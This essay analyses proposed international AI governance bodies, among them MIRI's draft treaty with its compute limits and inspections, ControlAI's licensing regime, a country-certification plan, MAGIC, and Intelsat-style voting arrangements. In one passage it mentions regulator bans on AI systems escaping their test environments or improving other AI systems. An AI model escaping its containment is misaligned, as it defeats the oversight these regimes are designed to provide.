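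The United States and Russia ran their nuclear arms treaties in a similar way, through a joint commission that decided by consensus. Wasil and colleagues note that the commission settled disputes under the first of these treaties, but it could not restart inspections under the latest one after Russia stopped them in 2022. Those treaties also limited only the two countries that controlled them, whereas MIRI's draft would have two governments supervise everyone else.

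The draft makes up for the weak Council by relying on two rivals, the United States and China, to watch each other. Each would run its own checks through its intelligence agencies, and the Technical Body would have to give both of them everything it collected. Any member with credible evidence of a forbidden project could also take "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing a data centre. The member would have to publish its reasons and, except in an emergency, try measures such as sanctions first. The Council would review the action afterwards, but the United States or China could presumably veto criticism of its own actions. Unlike Baruch's plan, this draft keeps a veto in the Council, but it lets governments act without the Council's approval.

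The two Council members could also amend the treaty by themselves. The drafters' commentary refers to "substantial support from the parties", but the article on amendments requires the Council only to send the other members its proposal and reasons.

Leaving would be much harder than leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A government would have to give twelve months' notice, instead of that treaty's three, and then surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It would still face attack if it later tried to build superintelligence. Most members would have very little say in decisions, and these terms would effectively remove the freedom to leave, which Tobin thought could substitute for having a say.

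### What inspectors would need to see

A hypothetical university laboratory in São Paulo has twenty-four H100s and wants to train a Portuguese language model with 5 × 10²² FLOP, which would take about twenty-four days.

Brazil would have to register the chips' location, type, number, connections and, where available, serial numbers, and update the register every ninety days. The laboratory would probably have to move them to a larger monitored data centre and use them remotely. Each later move would need fourteen days' notice and the Technical Body's approval. Even a broken chip would count until officials certified its destruction. Inspectors would watch the data centre through cameras, measure its electricity use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check that the laboratory had described it honestly. If they could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator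 would have to switch them off.

Before training began, Brazil would report the project to the Technical Body and give its staff supervised access to all the code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be present and approve the training in writing, which makes this part of the inspection a kind of licence. Either could refuse. The draft sets no deadline for their decision and gives the laboratory no appeal. The Technical Body could later ask for copies of the unfinished model and pause the training if it looked dangerous.

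Training data can contain medical records, bank details and trade secrets. The draft therefore requires staff to log their access and forbids inspectors from taking data out of the building. But the treaty would also openly require the Technical Body to share information about the project with the US and Chinese governments, whereas Iran accuses the IAEA of passing information to its enemies in secret.

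Inspections would also cover individual researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that around 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. American and Chinese officials could interview people who had worked on restricted subjects or now worked in related fields. The Technical Body could also track where these people were employed, whereas OPCW inspectors mostly visit sites. The two governments could place auditors inside high-risk organisations.

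### Checking chips without reading secrets

Privacy-preserving verification is meant to prove that an AI developer kept to a limit without revealing the developer's code, data or model, much as an electricity meter measures how much power a household has used without showing what the power was used for.

One inspection method is confidential computing, in which a chip runs a program in a protected area and produces evidence about it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that current versions on AI chips do not work for jobs spread across several chips, although frontier training uses hundreds or thousands. For now, the method suits small tasks better than the training that a treaty would most need to check, but Nvidia has said that a later generation will offer broader support.

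Another approach puts the monitoring equipment outside the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that rival governments could both trust to record the data entering and leaving a cluster. The design is schematic, and inspectors would need further methods to work out from the recordings whether the cluster had broken a rule. Researchers are also trying to identify what chips are doing from physical signals, as in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026).

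Cameras and guarded gates are much closer to ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates joint monitoring of what enters and leaves a data centre as highly feasible and possible in less than two years. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds checking building plans for hidden rooms, as IAEA inspectors already do at nuclear sites. These methods can show that nobody has removed or added chips, but not what the chips are calculating. The same paper warns that methods focused on AI chips would fail if developers learned to train models across thousands of ordinary consumer devices.

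Scher and colleagues expect secure monitoring on the chips themselves to take another two to five years. Until then, they would rely on on-site inspectors or have the chips turned off. A government that signed soon would therefore be accepting intrusive inspections on the promise of more private ones later.

### A limit that has to keep falling

A fixed limit on compute restrains capability only while the compute needed to reach a given capability stays the same. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this amount falls by a factor of three each year as training methods improve. At that rate, holding capability constant for five years would mean lowering a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP by a factor of 243 (3⁵), to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is less than half the amount the draft now exempts from any reporting.

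The limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall too. Sixteen H100s now need about two years to reach the banned level, but five years from now they would need three days. The last column of the table shows how small an unmonitored cluster would have to be to keep the two-year delay.

| Years from now | Training ban (FLOP) | Time sixteen H100s need to reach it | Largest unmonitored cluster (H100s) |
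|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁴ | 2 years | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days | 0.2 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 3 days | 0.07 |

According to MIRI, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer computer hardware. By the fifth year, then, an inspectorate that had started with data centres and well-equipped laboratories would have to cover ordinary home computers. This would add many millions of owners, though the drafters give no estimate. Covering them would also be unworkable on the drafters' own timetable. They expect governments to find the largest clusters on the first day and clusters of sixteen chips within two years, but they mark the time needed to register single chips as "Never".

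The Director-General could lower the limits immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. The draft treaty treats the limits as technical definitions, so lowering them would require neither an amendment nor a vote in any national parliament. American voters could press their president to veto a lower limit, but Brazilian voters could not do the same because their government would have no veto. The treaty also sets no minimum for the limits, so lowering one number could bring millions more people under the inspectorate's authority without formally changing its subject or powers.

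Scher and colleagues foresaw this problem, and it is their main reason for restricting research. They think monitoring consumer computers might be impossible and would be morally undesirable. The limits could stay where they are if the restrictions stopped all progress, but if compute needs still fell by a factor of 1.5 each year, the threshold for the ban would drop to about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP after five years and the cluster limit to about two H100s. One big discovery could also undo years of restraint. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. The draft includes broad powers over research from the start, with the aim of avoiding inspections of home computers later.

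### Consent or surveillance

One argument that this inspection would be limited in scope is that only a few companies are central to producing AI chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced processors in them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine that TSMC needs. Inspectors could therefore follow new chips from a few factories without searching homes. Private owners would keep their chips and could use them for permitted work. The United States already stations two inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant and stops slaughterhouses from operating unless inspectors are present.

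Governments that joined would also agree to inspection, and each would enforce the research rules through its own agency and laws. National courts could review that enforcement, as European judges reviewed the EU's own sanctions measures in the Kadi case. A Brazilian researcher might be able to challenge a Brazilian fine, but not an American inspector's refusal to approve her project.

Scher and colleagues answer the charge that their plan could help authoritarian governments by arguing that the present course is more dangerous. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence it could control, one to ten people might hold power over it. This is a serious argument for restraining companies, but it does not show that voters would control the inspectors. Scher and colleagues mention safeguards such as transparency and narrowly defined authority, but leave most of the details for later.

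Critics of surveillance can point to the methods the drafters list for finding chips, which include informants, sting operations, electricity records and interviews with technicians. Intelligence agencies would do much of this work, and even in democracies citizens see little of what these agencies do. China's government, which its citizens cannot vote out, would have an equal say over what researchers in other countries may publish. If Americans elected a president who wanted to lift a restriction on research, China could veto the change.

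The consent of many smaller countries would also mean little, because their voters would not have much choice about joining. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the treaty, and the drafters suggest sanctions where incentives fail.

Inspections could also expand from how models are trained to how they are used. Scher and colleagues thought that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to do much dangerous AI research. If later models were capable enough, officials would have to check what people asked them to do, which Scher and colleagues admit would be more invasive. A treaty signed later could therefore start with a broader mandate.

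The argument that inspection powers can be kept narrow is convincing for large data centres, which are few, easy to see, and owned by companies that can defend themselves. Thiel's fear of a government recording every keystroke seems exaggerated if the system stops there, but much more reasonable if the limits reach home computers or inspectors examine what people type into a model. The research rules are also hard to defend as a narrow power, because officials would have to decide whether an idea might "significantly increase" a model's capabilities. A doctoral student could lose years of work over that judgment. American law already treats some nuclear information as secret from the moment someone creates it. The Supreme Court has never settled whether this violates free speech, and the government dropped a 1979 case that might have decided the question.

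### Doubts about the nuclear model

Supporters of AI inspection often cite the IAEA as a model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) praises the agency's combined use of site visits, cameras, environmental samples, satellite images and records of nuclear material, because evidence from one source can reveal deception in another. It also credits the agency with uncovering Iran's secret enrichment sites, although an exiled opposition group had exposed them first.

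*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure uranium, but inspectors of AI capabilities would have nothing equivalent to measure. An agency modeled on the IAEA would lack the physical evidence that makes the IAEA's findings credible. Vadim Kozyulin, a political scientist at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that verifying a comprehensive ban was technically almost impossible, citing the secrecy of advanced projects, the number of users and the mixture of civilian and military uses.

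*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) adds that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation. Unlike uranium, a finished model can also be copied by anyone once its developer releases it. But the paper cites a 2023 reply by Baker, who argued that AI verification could be manageable if inspectors concentrated on chips and governments prepared the methods early.

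Baker's reply is persuasive about large clusters, where inspectors would mostly be counting. It does not answer the objection about capabilities, because somebody still has to decide how much compute is dangerous. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, acknowledges that it is difficult to tell benign AI from dangerous AI. The officials who set the limits would have a great deal of discretion, even if the inspectors had as little as those who check stocks of thiodiglycol.

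Other proposals would start with weaker powers. Gabriel Accascina, a former UN development official, suggested in July 2026 that a small UN unit could test new models if AI companies invited it, as they already invite British and American government institutes. He concedes that neither the United States nor China seems very interested, but says that nuclear inspection looked just as unlikely in 1953. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats inspections of data centres as a long-term goal, noting that the IAEA took thirteen years to get its standard inspection agreement. It also says that American drug companies lobbied against inspections for biological weapons in the 1990s to protect their trade secrets. AI companies would have similar reasons to resist. A voluntary unit would intrude much less, but a company that disliked its findings could stop inviting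 it.

### The five questions

| Question | What the draft provides | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorised the power? | The governments that join | Any role for parliaments when the limits change |
| Who can see its use? | The United States and China see everything, and the public gets the reasons for an attack | Regular public reports on inspections |
| Who can challenge a decision? | Governments can complain to the Council, and researchers can ask officials to clarify or change the research rules | A court, or an appeal for companies and researchers |
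| Who can reverse it? | The Technical Body can change its own decisions, and either Council member can veto them | Independent review |
| Who can remove the officials, or withdraw the power? | The United States and China, acting together | A vote for other members, or an end date |

Both governments would have to agree to dismiss the Director-General, so neither could arrange a dismissal alone, the way the United States arranged Bustani's. But either could block the appointment of a successor, as the United States has done with WTO judges, and the draft has no procedure for filling the post if the two governments disagree.

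Governments could fill some of these gaps without making inspection less effective. A tribunal like the Seabed Disputes Chamber could hear the São Paulo laboratory's appeal in private. The treaty could also require national parliaments to approve any training limit below 10²² FLOP. Giving other members a vote would be harder to reconcile with the design, because the drafters wanted the rules to change quickly and so required only a few governments to agree.

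## Proposed bodies that would license AI development

MIRI's draft treaty would ban most large training runs. Other proposals would let a company train a large model once a regulator had approved its precautions. Such a regulator would have more discretion than an inspector counting chips, because it would have to judge whether the precautions were good enough.

If some countries regulated AI more strictly than others, companies could move to the most lenient ones. Under one proposal, an international commission would limit what any country may license. Under another, an international organisation would certify countries whose licensing laws met a minimum standard, and its members would restrict trade with uncertified countries.

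### A ceiling or a floor

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, proposed an international AI commission in *A Narrow Path* (2024). Governments would start with bans and licences at home, which ControlAI hoped would prevent superintelligence for twenty years. International institutions would then stop rivalry between states from undoing these measures. These institutions would include the commission, which would set compute limits, and a tribunal for disputes.

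ControlAI's brief for governments, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, describes the national part of the licensing system. An independent regulator would issue the licences, and its AI Safety Board would set the thresholds and could order companies to shut models down. The regulator would also enforce some bans on models of any size, such as bans on AI systems escaping their test environment or improving other AI systems. A company that broke these bans could lose its licences and face prosecution, and the regulator could delete its models.

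*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries but not companies. To qualify, a country would need licensing laws that met minimum standards and a regulator able to enforce them. Certified countries could ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries and refuse to sell those countries AI chips.

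Aviation already works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each country supervises its airlines and publishes the results. The agency cannot ground an aircraft, but the United States can ban a country's airlines if that country's supervision falls short.

No country could license a model above the commission's limit. The certification standards would be a minimum, and each country could add stricter rules of its own. Under both plans, national regulators would issue the licences.

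| Licence | ControlAI | Trager and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁴ FLOP, given as an example |
| Running a data centre | Above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second | Above 1,000 advanced chips, given as an example |
| Being an AI developer | No separate licence | Above a set amount of training compute |
| Building on a licensed model | Required, but automatic if capabilities barely change | No separate licence |

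A data centre at ControlAI's limit would have about a hundred H100 chips, which would need more than three years at full speed to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. The regulator would therefore know about many data centres long before they could train a model that needed a licence.

### Where the plans fit, and what governments have adopted

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four types of institution. Both plans resemble one of them, the Advanced AI Governance Organization, which would set standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance, which could include issuing licences or certificates. There are three other types, one each for building scientific consensus, widening access to AI and carrying out safety research. Ho and colleagues expected a standard-setting body to have trouble attracting members, keeping up with the technology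 and limiting its own scope.

The Institute for Law and AI's review, *International AI Institutions*, sorts 49 proposals into seven models. ControlAI's commission best fits the model for enforcing standards or restrictions. Certification combines that model with the one for coordinating national regulation. The review leaves open whether such bodies should decide by consensus or majority, and how they should update their mandates. Those choices would largely determine how much control voters had.

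No international body yet licenses AI developers or certifies countries to license them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk and requires its developer to assess and reduce that risk, but the developer doesn't have to apply for permission. The British version of ControlAI's brief says the government had promised to give its AI Safety Institute, an advisory body, a basis in law. The government's September 2026 update on AI listed no bill on frontier AI.

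OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* calls for a US federal framework that goes beyond voluntary commitments. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands already restrict sales of AI chips or chipmaking equipment to China, which is a partial precedent for the certification plan. It is only partial because these restrictions target a rival, and China cannot end them by passing a good licensing law.

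### A company in Santiago loses its application

Suppose a Chilean company wants to train a model using 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The regulator in Santiago refuses a licence because it thinks the finished model would be easy to steal.

Under ControlAI's proposal, the company would have submitted a detailed plan for reducing risks, including a way to shut the model down. The brief does not say whether the regulator must give reasons for a refusal, or where the company could appeal. Chilean law would probably cover both, since courts in most democracies can review a regulator's decisions. If the regulator had ignored evidence of better security, a judge could order it to reconsider.

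A judge could do much less if the commission had lowered the ceiling to 10²⁵ FLOP. The regulator would then have to refuse the licence, and a court that ordered one would put Chile in breach of the treaty. The company would have to go to the international tribunal, which could hear its case only if the treaty gave companies access, as the Law of the Sea convention does for seabed contractors. Chilean voters could elect a government that wanted a higher ceiling, but that government would still have to persuade the commission.

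Under the certification plan, the regulator would apply a law passed by Chile's Congress. The company could go to a Chilean court in the same way. If it lost, it could ask Congress to relax the security rules, which Congress could do without any foreign government's permission. National parliaments would therefore remain in the delegation chain after the system started, whereas under ControlAI's plan they could change the rules only below the ceiling.

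If Chile relaxed its rules below the minimum standard, however, the International AI Organization could withdraw its certification. Other countries could then stop selling Chile AI chips and refuse goods whose supply chains included Chilean AI. Interpreted broadly, this import restriction could affect a fruit exporter that used a Chilean model to sort cherries, even though the exporter had broken no rule and been given no hearing.

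The organisation would check whether Chile took enough precautions but not whether it treated applicants fairly, so it would put no comparable pressure on a regulator that was too strict. The minimum standards could require regulators to give written reasons, meet a deadline and allow an appeal to a court. A country could then lose its certification for denying companies a fair procedure, as well as for neglecting safety.

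| Question | ControlAI's plan | Certification plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorised the power? | Parliaments that ratify the treaty and pass licensing laws | Parliaments that pass licensing laws |
| Who can see its use? | The brief requires no public record of licensing decisions | The organisation could publish its audits of countries, as the aviation agency does |
| Who can challenge a decision? | The company, in a national court where the law allows it | The company, in a national court, but a country that loses certification has no specified appeal |
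| Who can reverse it? | The regulator or a court, as long as the model stays below the ceiling | The regulator, a court or parliament, but the country may lose certification |
| Who can remove the officials, or withdraw the power? | Voters can replace their own government, but only the members together can change the commission | Voters can replace their own government, and a country can leave if it accepts the trade penalties |

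### How free a small country would be to refuse

Trager and colleagues point out that the organisation they propose would not need powers granted by treaty, because countries would follow its standards to keep their access to trade. This would help it start quickly. But a parliament might then never vote on whether to join, and would first consider the standards when the government presented a licensing bill and warned that exports depended on passing it.

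A stronger version of the plan would require certified countries to write the trade restrictions into their own laws. International penalties often fail because each government hopes that another will bear the cost of imposing them. Here the penalties would apply unless governments acted to stop them, so enforcement would be more reliable. But Chile's Congress would have to punish other countries to keep Chile certified, even if Chilean voters thought a particular penalty unfair.

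Large countries would have much more freedom than small ones to refuse the standards. Trager and colleagues accept that the system could weaken or end if a few important markets left. Other governments would therefore have a strong reason to change the standards if the United States refused to comply, whereas most of the cost of a refusal by Chile would fall on Chileans. Chile could argue at the WTO that an American import ban broke trade rules, but if the United States lost, it could block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no judges.

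The Financial Action Task Force, one of the models for the plan, has about forty members but sets standards against money laundering for some two hundred countries and territories. It backs those standards with this kind of pressure. When it publicly lists a country as a weak performer, foreign banks may treat customers from that country with suspicion. Most of the two hundred take part only through regional bodies, so their voters have even less influence than Norway's would have on a council of thirty-five.

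Certification could also give the parliaments of small countries expertise they could not otherwise afford. After an aviation audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States helped to train its officials. Trager and colleagues want their organisation to offer similar help, and to inspect companies for governments that ask. Those governments would still impose any penalties, but a small parliament would depend on foreign staff for the evidence against its own companies.

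More countries now have an AI industry that trade penalties could damage. ICT4Peace's *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (2026) describes states investing heavily in computing centres and domestically trained models. A country's consent still means something under the threat of trade penalties, since its parliament writes the law and may agree with it. But if refusing would cut the country off from chips and customers, a vote in favour is weak evidence of what the voters wanted.

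### Licences for speech and research

For much of the seventeenth century, until the law lapsed in 1695, England required publishers to have books licensed. Millions of people now get information from AI models, so governments could similarly use AI licences to control what people read. China has required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" since 2023.

Trager and colleagues would limit the international standards to shared dangers, such as threats to public safety, and leave matters like privacy to each country. Chileans would therefore not have to adopt China's rules on speech, but people in China would still be unprotected, because the standards set only a minimum and a certified government could add political conditions. The organisation could refuse to certify governments that did this, but China would then probably not join.

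National courts give citizens of democracies better protection. American courts usually require speech licences to have narrow criteria and quick judicial review, though they have not settled how far training an AI model counts as speech. A safety regulator could reduce the danger by publishing its tests and never judging a model by its answers to political questions.

ControlAI's ban on AI systems that improve other AI systems is a greater threat to research, because it applies below the licensing thresholds. When ControlAI announced *A Narrow Path*, one reader called this ban too unpopular to implement. ControlAI replied that it would cover only "found systems", which developers produce by mathematical optimisation, and not code written by people. Another reader objected, convincingly, that this definition seemed to include ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system. Under the brief's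 wording, a student who asked a chatbot to improve the training code for a small model might break the ban.

### Whether licences would keep out new companies

If preparing an application cost 5 million dollars, it would add 0.5 per cent to the cost of a billion-dollar training run and about 17 per cent to the cost of a 30-million-dollar run. Established companies could therefore support licensing for good reasons and still benefit from the burden on smaller rivals.

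Those companies would also influence the rules. Trager and colleagues note that a small number of private organisations hold most of the expertise needed to write standards. Two of their co-authors worked at Microsoft, and Ho worked at Google DeepMind. These ties show how hard it would be to find experts with no connection to the industry, though they do not discredit the proposals. The same closeness between regulator and industry has led to accusations of capture at the International Seabed Authority.

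Under the American version of ControlAI's brief, the regulator would automatically approve new applications that were substantially similar to existing licences and brought no significant increase in capability. That would save the regulator time, but it would mostly help companies that already had licences. A newcomer could not easily show that its model resembled a rival's if the rival kept the details secret.

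Supporters reply that licensing would affect only the largest projects. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* favours a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP that rises over time. It says only a few companies can train models on that scale, and they do so once or twice a year. At that threshold, the cost of computing would keep out far more companies than the licensing paperwork would.

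But a rising threshold based on compute alone would protect newcomers while leaving some dangerous models unlicensed. As with MIRI's limits, better training methods would let companies stay below the threshold and still build models as capable as the licensed ones. If the regulator lowered the threshold to cover those models, many smaller companies would need licences too.

Testing a model's capabilities would help, but someone would have to choose the tests. Representing groups outside the industry could limit the industry's influence over that choice. For example, the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, gives environmental, social and economic members equal voting power in its assembly.

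Better remedies would help too. A reader of ControlAI's announcement suggested letting companies sue for damages if the regulator shut down a model needlessly. Letting them also sue over wrongly refused licenses could save a small company that ran out of money while waiting for a judge. The EU avoids part of this problem by fining providers that break its rules instead of licensing them in advance.

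### Which governments would set the standards

Trager and colleagues suggest reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. They argue that this extra influence may be needed to get powerful states to join, even if it makes the organisation less fair. Other seats would go to less advanced countries, technical experts and civil society groups.

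That argument has force, because a licensing system without the United States or China would miss most frontier developers. But the countries that hosted the companies would have more say over the standards than the people who lived under them. Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI* notes that whoever writes the benchmarks "decides what counts as safe, capable and trustworthy". If countries voted in proportion to the size of their economies, one option that Trager and colleagues mention, the United States and China would together have more than 40 per cent of the votes and Chile about 0.3 per cent.

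United Nations University's *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2023) calls for a system that amplifies the voices of less powerful countries. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) recommends regional consultations and open written submissions for the UN's talks. Consultation would let Chileans comment on a standard but not stop it. They would have more protection if a new standard needed both a majority of the countries that host frontier developers and a majority of those that do not, though this would slow the response to a new danger.

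Under ControlAI's plan, a commission that included China could keep the ceiling in place even if Americans elected a Congress that wanted to license larger models. MIRI's draft has the same problem. The counterargument is that China would be unlikely to accept the ceiling without a vote, and that American voters would gain some control over Chinese companies in return. The value of that exchange would depend on whether anyone could verify China's compliance.

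Verification is also difficult under the certification plan, because each country's own regulator would oversee its companies. A regulator in a one-party state is unlikely to expose a project that the party wants. Trager and colleagues suggest tracking who owns advanced chips and where they are, which would give the organisation some evidence independent of the government it was assessing. They also say a small group of countries could start without the rest. If these were all democracies, no authoritarian government would vote on their limits, but the plan would not cover developers in China.

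The certification plan gives democracies more protection against unwelcome votes because each parliament can still reject a standard and accept the consequences, though this protects the American Congress much better than the Chilean one.

Chile could also find it harder to refuse as the mandate grew. Trager and colleagues would begin with dangerous frontier models but say their approach could later cover other harms, including algorithmic bias. If every new standard carried the same trade penalties, a parliament that rejected only the rules on bias would risk its country's supply of chips. The Centre for International Governance Innovation's *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* proposes a general treaty with separate protocols for particular dangers. If each protocol were ratified separately and carried its own penalties, Chile could accept the rules on dangerous models and refuse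 the rest.

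## Proposed bodies that would allocate computing power

Some proposals would put computing power under international control by capping how much anyone may use to train a model, by giving one international laboratory the sole right to exceed the cap, or by setting up a joint project in which countries hold shares and votes. All of them respond to the possibility of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do nearly all the mental work people do.

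### A cap, a laboratory and a joint venture

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a short draft treaty that would ban anyone from developing, possessing or using a model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers of models trained with between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits. Members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap, which Miotti expected them to lower as training methods improved. The treaty would take effect sixty days after the second country ratified it.

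A cap limits the size of each training run equally for every country, but it does not distribute chips among them. A country with a million H100 chips could train thousands of models a year just below 10²⁴ FLOP, while a country with no chips could train none. The draft leaves the harder choices to an agency that members promise to negotiate later. The agency would adjust the cap and do its own research on the most powerful systems, and it could lift the cap once it had compelling evidence that it could build them safely. The draft contains no voting rule for the agency or for the yearly conference.

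*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) describes a laboratory that would be the only organisation in the world allowed to train models above a cap on computing power. Member governments would require cloud companies to refuse jobs above the cap, and would restrict sales of AI chips to countries that did not join. In some versions, MAGIC would also run a "compute bank" that outside researchers could use remotely.

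Any country could join MAGIC, but only selected scientists would see its most advanced research. These scientists would work in separate groups and could go to prison for revealing secrets. MAGIC would vet its findings before sharing them, even with scientists from member countries. It would distribute discoveries, and eventually profits, "equitably" among the members. *Taking control* (2023), which Miotti wrote with Akash Wasil, claims that MAGIC would give the world "democratic oversight" of dangerous AI. But Hausenloy and colleagues describe no council, voting rule or appeals process, and they do not say who would decide what is equitable.

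These two plans quickly became outdated. Many existing models exceed Miotti's cap, and his treaty bans possession and use as well as training, so governments that adopted it now would have to shut those models down. Miotti went on to lead ControlAI, whose 2024 plan would require a license for training above 10²⁵ FLOP.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) suggested a joint venture modelled on the organisation that ran the world's communications satellites, but did not settle its membership, votes or enforcement. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) fills in many of those details. Its author, the philosopher William MacAskill, calls it work in progress and does not currently plan to take it further.

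### How Intelsat divided its votes

In the early 1960s the United States could have built a satellite network alone. Without a government plan, the network would probably have been a private monopoly run by the telephone company AT&T, which had little commercial reason to serve poor countries. The US government wanted to reach those countries before the Soviet Union did, so in 1964 it founded Intelsat with Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries. Members paid to use the satellites and received a return on the money they invested. Intelsat covered the whole world by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

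Each member's votes matched its investment, and both depended on how much it expected to use the system. The founding treaty, published in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gave the United States 61 per cent of the votes, Britain 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each. The United States could therefore win any ordinary vote alone. New members could together take no more than 17 per cent, so their joining could not reduce the American share below 50.6 per cent.

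Fourteen kinds of decision, including the budget and the type of satellite, required at least 12.5 votes on top of those of the largest member, the United States. France and West Germany together had 12.2, so the United States needed the support of at least one more country even if both agreed. On some of these matters, 8.5 extra votes were enough after sixty days of deadlock. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 between them, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them permanently.

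American voters had only indirect control over their country's 61 per cent share of Intelsat. A private company called Comsat held that share and also managed Intelsat's satellites. The president appointed three of Comsat's fifteen directors, while telecommunications companies and other shareholders chose six each.

The 1964 treaty also required members to negotiate a permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973. The text, published by the United Nations (1981), tied votes on Intelsat's board to actual use but capped each member's share at 40 per cent. Any excess was divided equally among the other members. If the United States had accounted for 52 per cent of the use on a board of twenty, the other nineteen members would have split the extra 12 per cent of the votes equally.

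Important decisions now needed the support of either at least four board members who together held two thirds of the votes, or all but three of the board members, however many votes they held. On a board of twenty, seventeen members could overrule the United States, which needed three allies to block a decision. Intelsat also had an assembly in which every country had one vote, but the board ran the satellites and could dismiss the director general for cause without asking the assembly.

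Intelsat's members were able to correct its unequal starting arrangement within ten years partly because everyone had expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. Forethought points out that an American lead in AI might grow instead, which would give the United States less reason to accept a smaller share later.

### Ten votes and no influence

A country's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. Suppose four countries own a joint AI project. Country A has 45 votes, B has 25, C has 20 and D has 10, and a proposal needs 60 votes to pass. Six combinations of countries can reach 60. A country is decisive in a combination if the proposal would fail without it.

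| Countries in favour | Votes | Decisive countries |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 70 | A and B |
| A and C | 65 | A and C |
| A, B and C | 90 | A |
| A, B and D | 80 | A and B |
| A, C and D | 75 | A and C |
| All four | 100 | A |

A accounts for six of the ten entries in the last column, B and C for two each, and D for none. A can block everything, since the other three have only 55 votes between them. D pays for a tenth of the project but never changes a result. Its government could truthfully tell its parliament that it had 10 per cent of the votes, and the parliament might not realise that those votes had no effect.

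A country can have a vote that never changes the result, as Luxembourg did in the early years of the European Economic Community when ministers decided on Commission proposals by weighted majority. Luxembourg had one of the seventeen votes, and a proposal needed twelve to pass. Every other country had two or four votes, so their votes in favor always added up to an even number and could never total eleven, the only case in which Luxembourg's vote would have mattered.

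The decision rule matters as much as the shares. If the four countries raised the threshold from 60 votes to 71, A and B could no longer pass a proposal alone. A would then be decisive four times out of ten, and B, C and D twice each. D would therefore have as much voting power as B without gaining any votes.

The method treats every combination of countries as equally likely, although some alliances are more likely than others. It also leaves out persuasion and bargaining. The Netherlands, for example, might hold few votes in an AI project, but its partners would listen to it because they need ASML's machines. Most of Intelsat's early decisions were unanimous, which may show that the Americans listened to their partners, or that the partners saw no point in voting against a member with a majority.

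The four countries could vote in other ways. Suppose D is poor but has 55 per cent of their combined population, while A has 20 per cent, C 15 and B 10. The threshold in the next table is still 60 per cent, so three of the four countries must agree if each has one vote.

| Country | Votes by investment | Votes by population | One vote each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 3 of 12 |
| B | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 3 of 12 |
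| C | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 3 of 12 |
| D | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 3 of 12 |

*How often each country is decisive*

Each voting rule puts someone at a clear disadvantage. Under population voting, A would pay 45 per cent of the costs but have less influence than D, so it would probably build its own project. On a world scale, India and China would have about 35 per cent of the votes and could together block anything that needed a two-thirds majority. One vote per country would give Naoero as much say as India. Population voting comes closest to treating people equally, but only where they can remove the governments that vote on their behalf.

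### The 52 per cent project

The founders under the 2026 plan would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would own 52 per cent of the project, and the other eight would share 15 per cent. The plan would reserve another 10 per cent for all countries that did not train forbidden models or attack members. Other governments and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but companies would have no votes. Forethought concedes that this group of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", and defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to put any international check on AGI.

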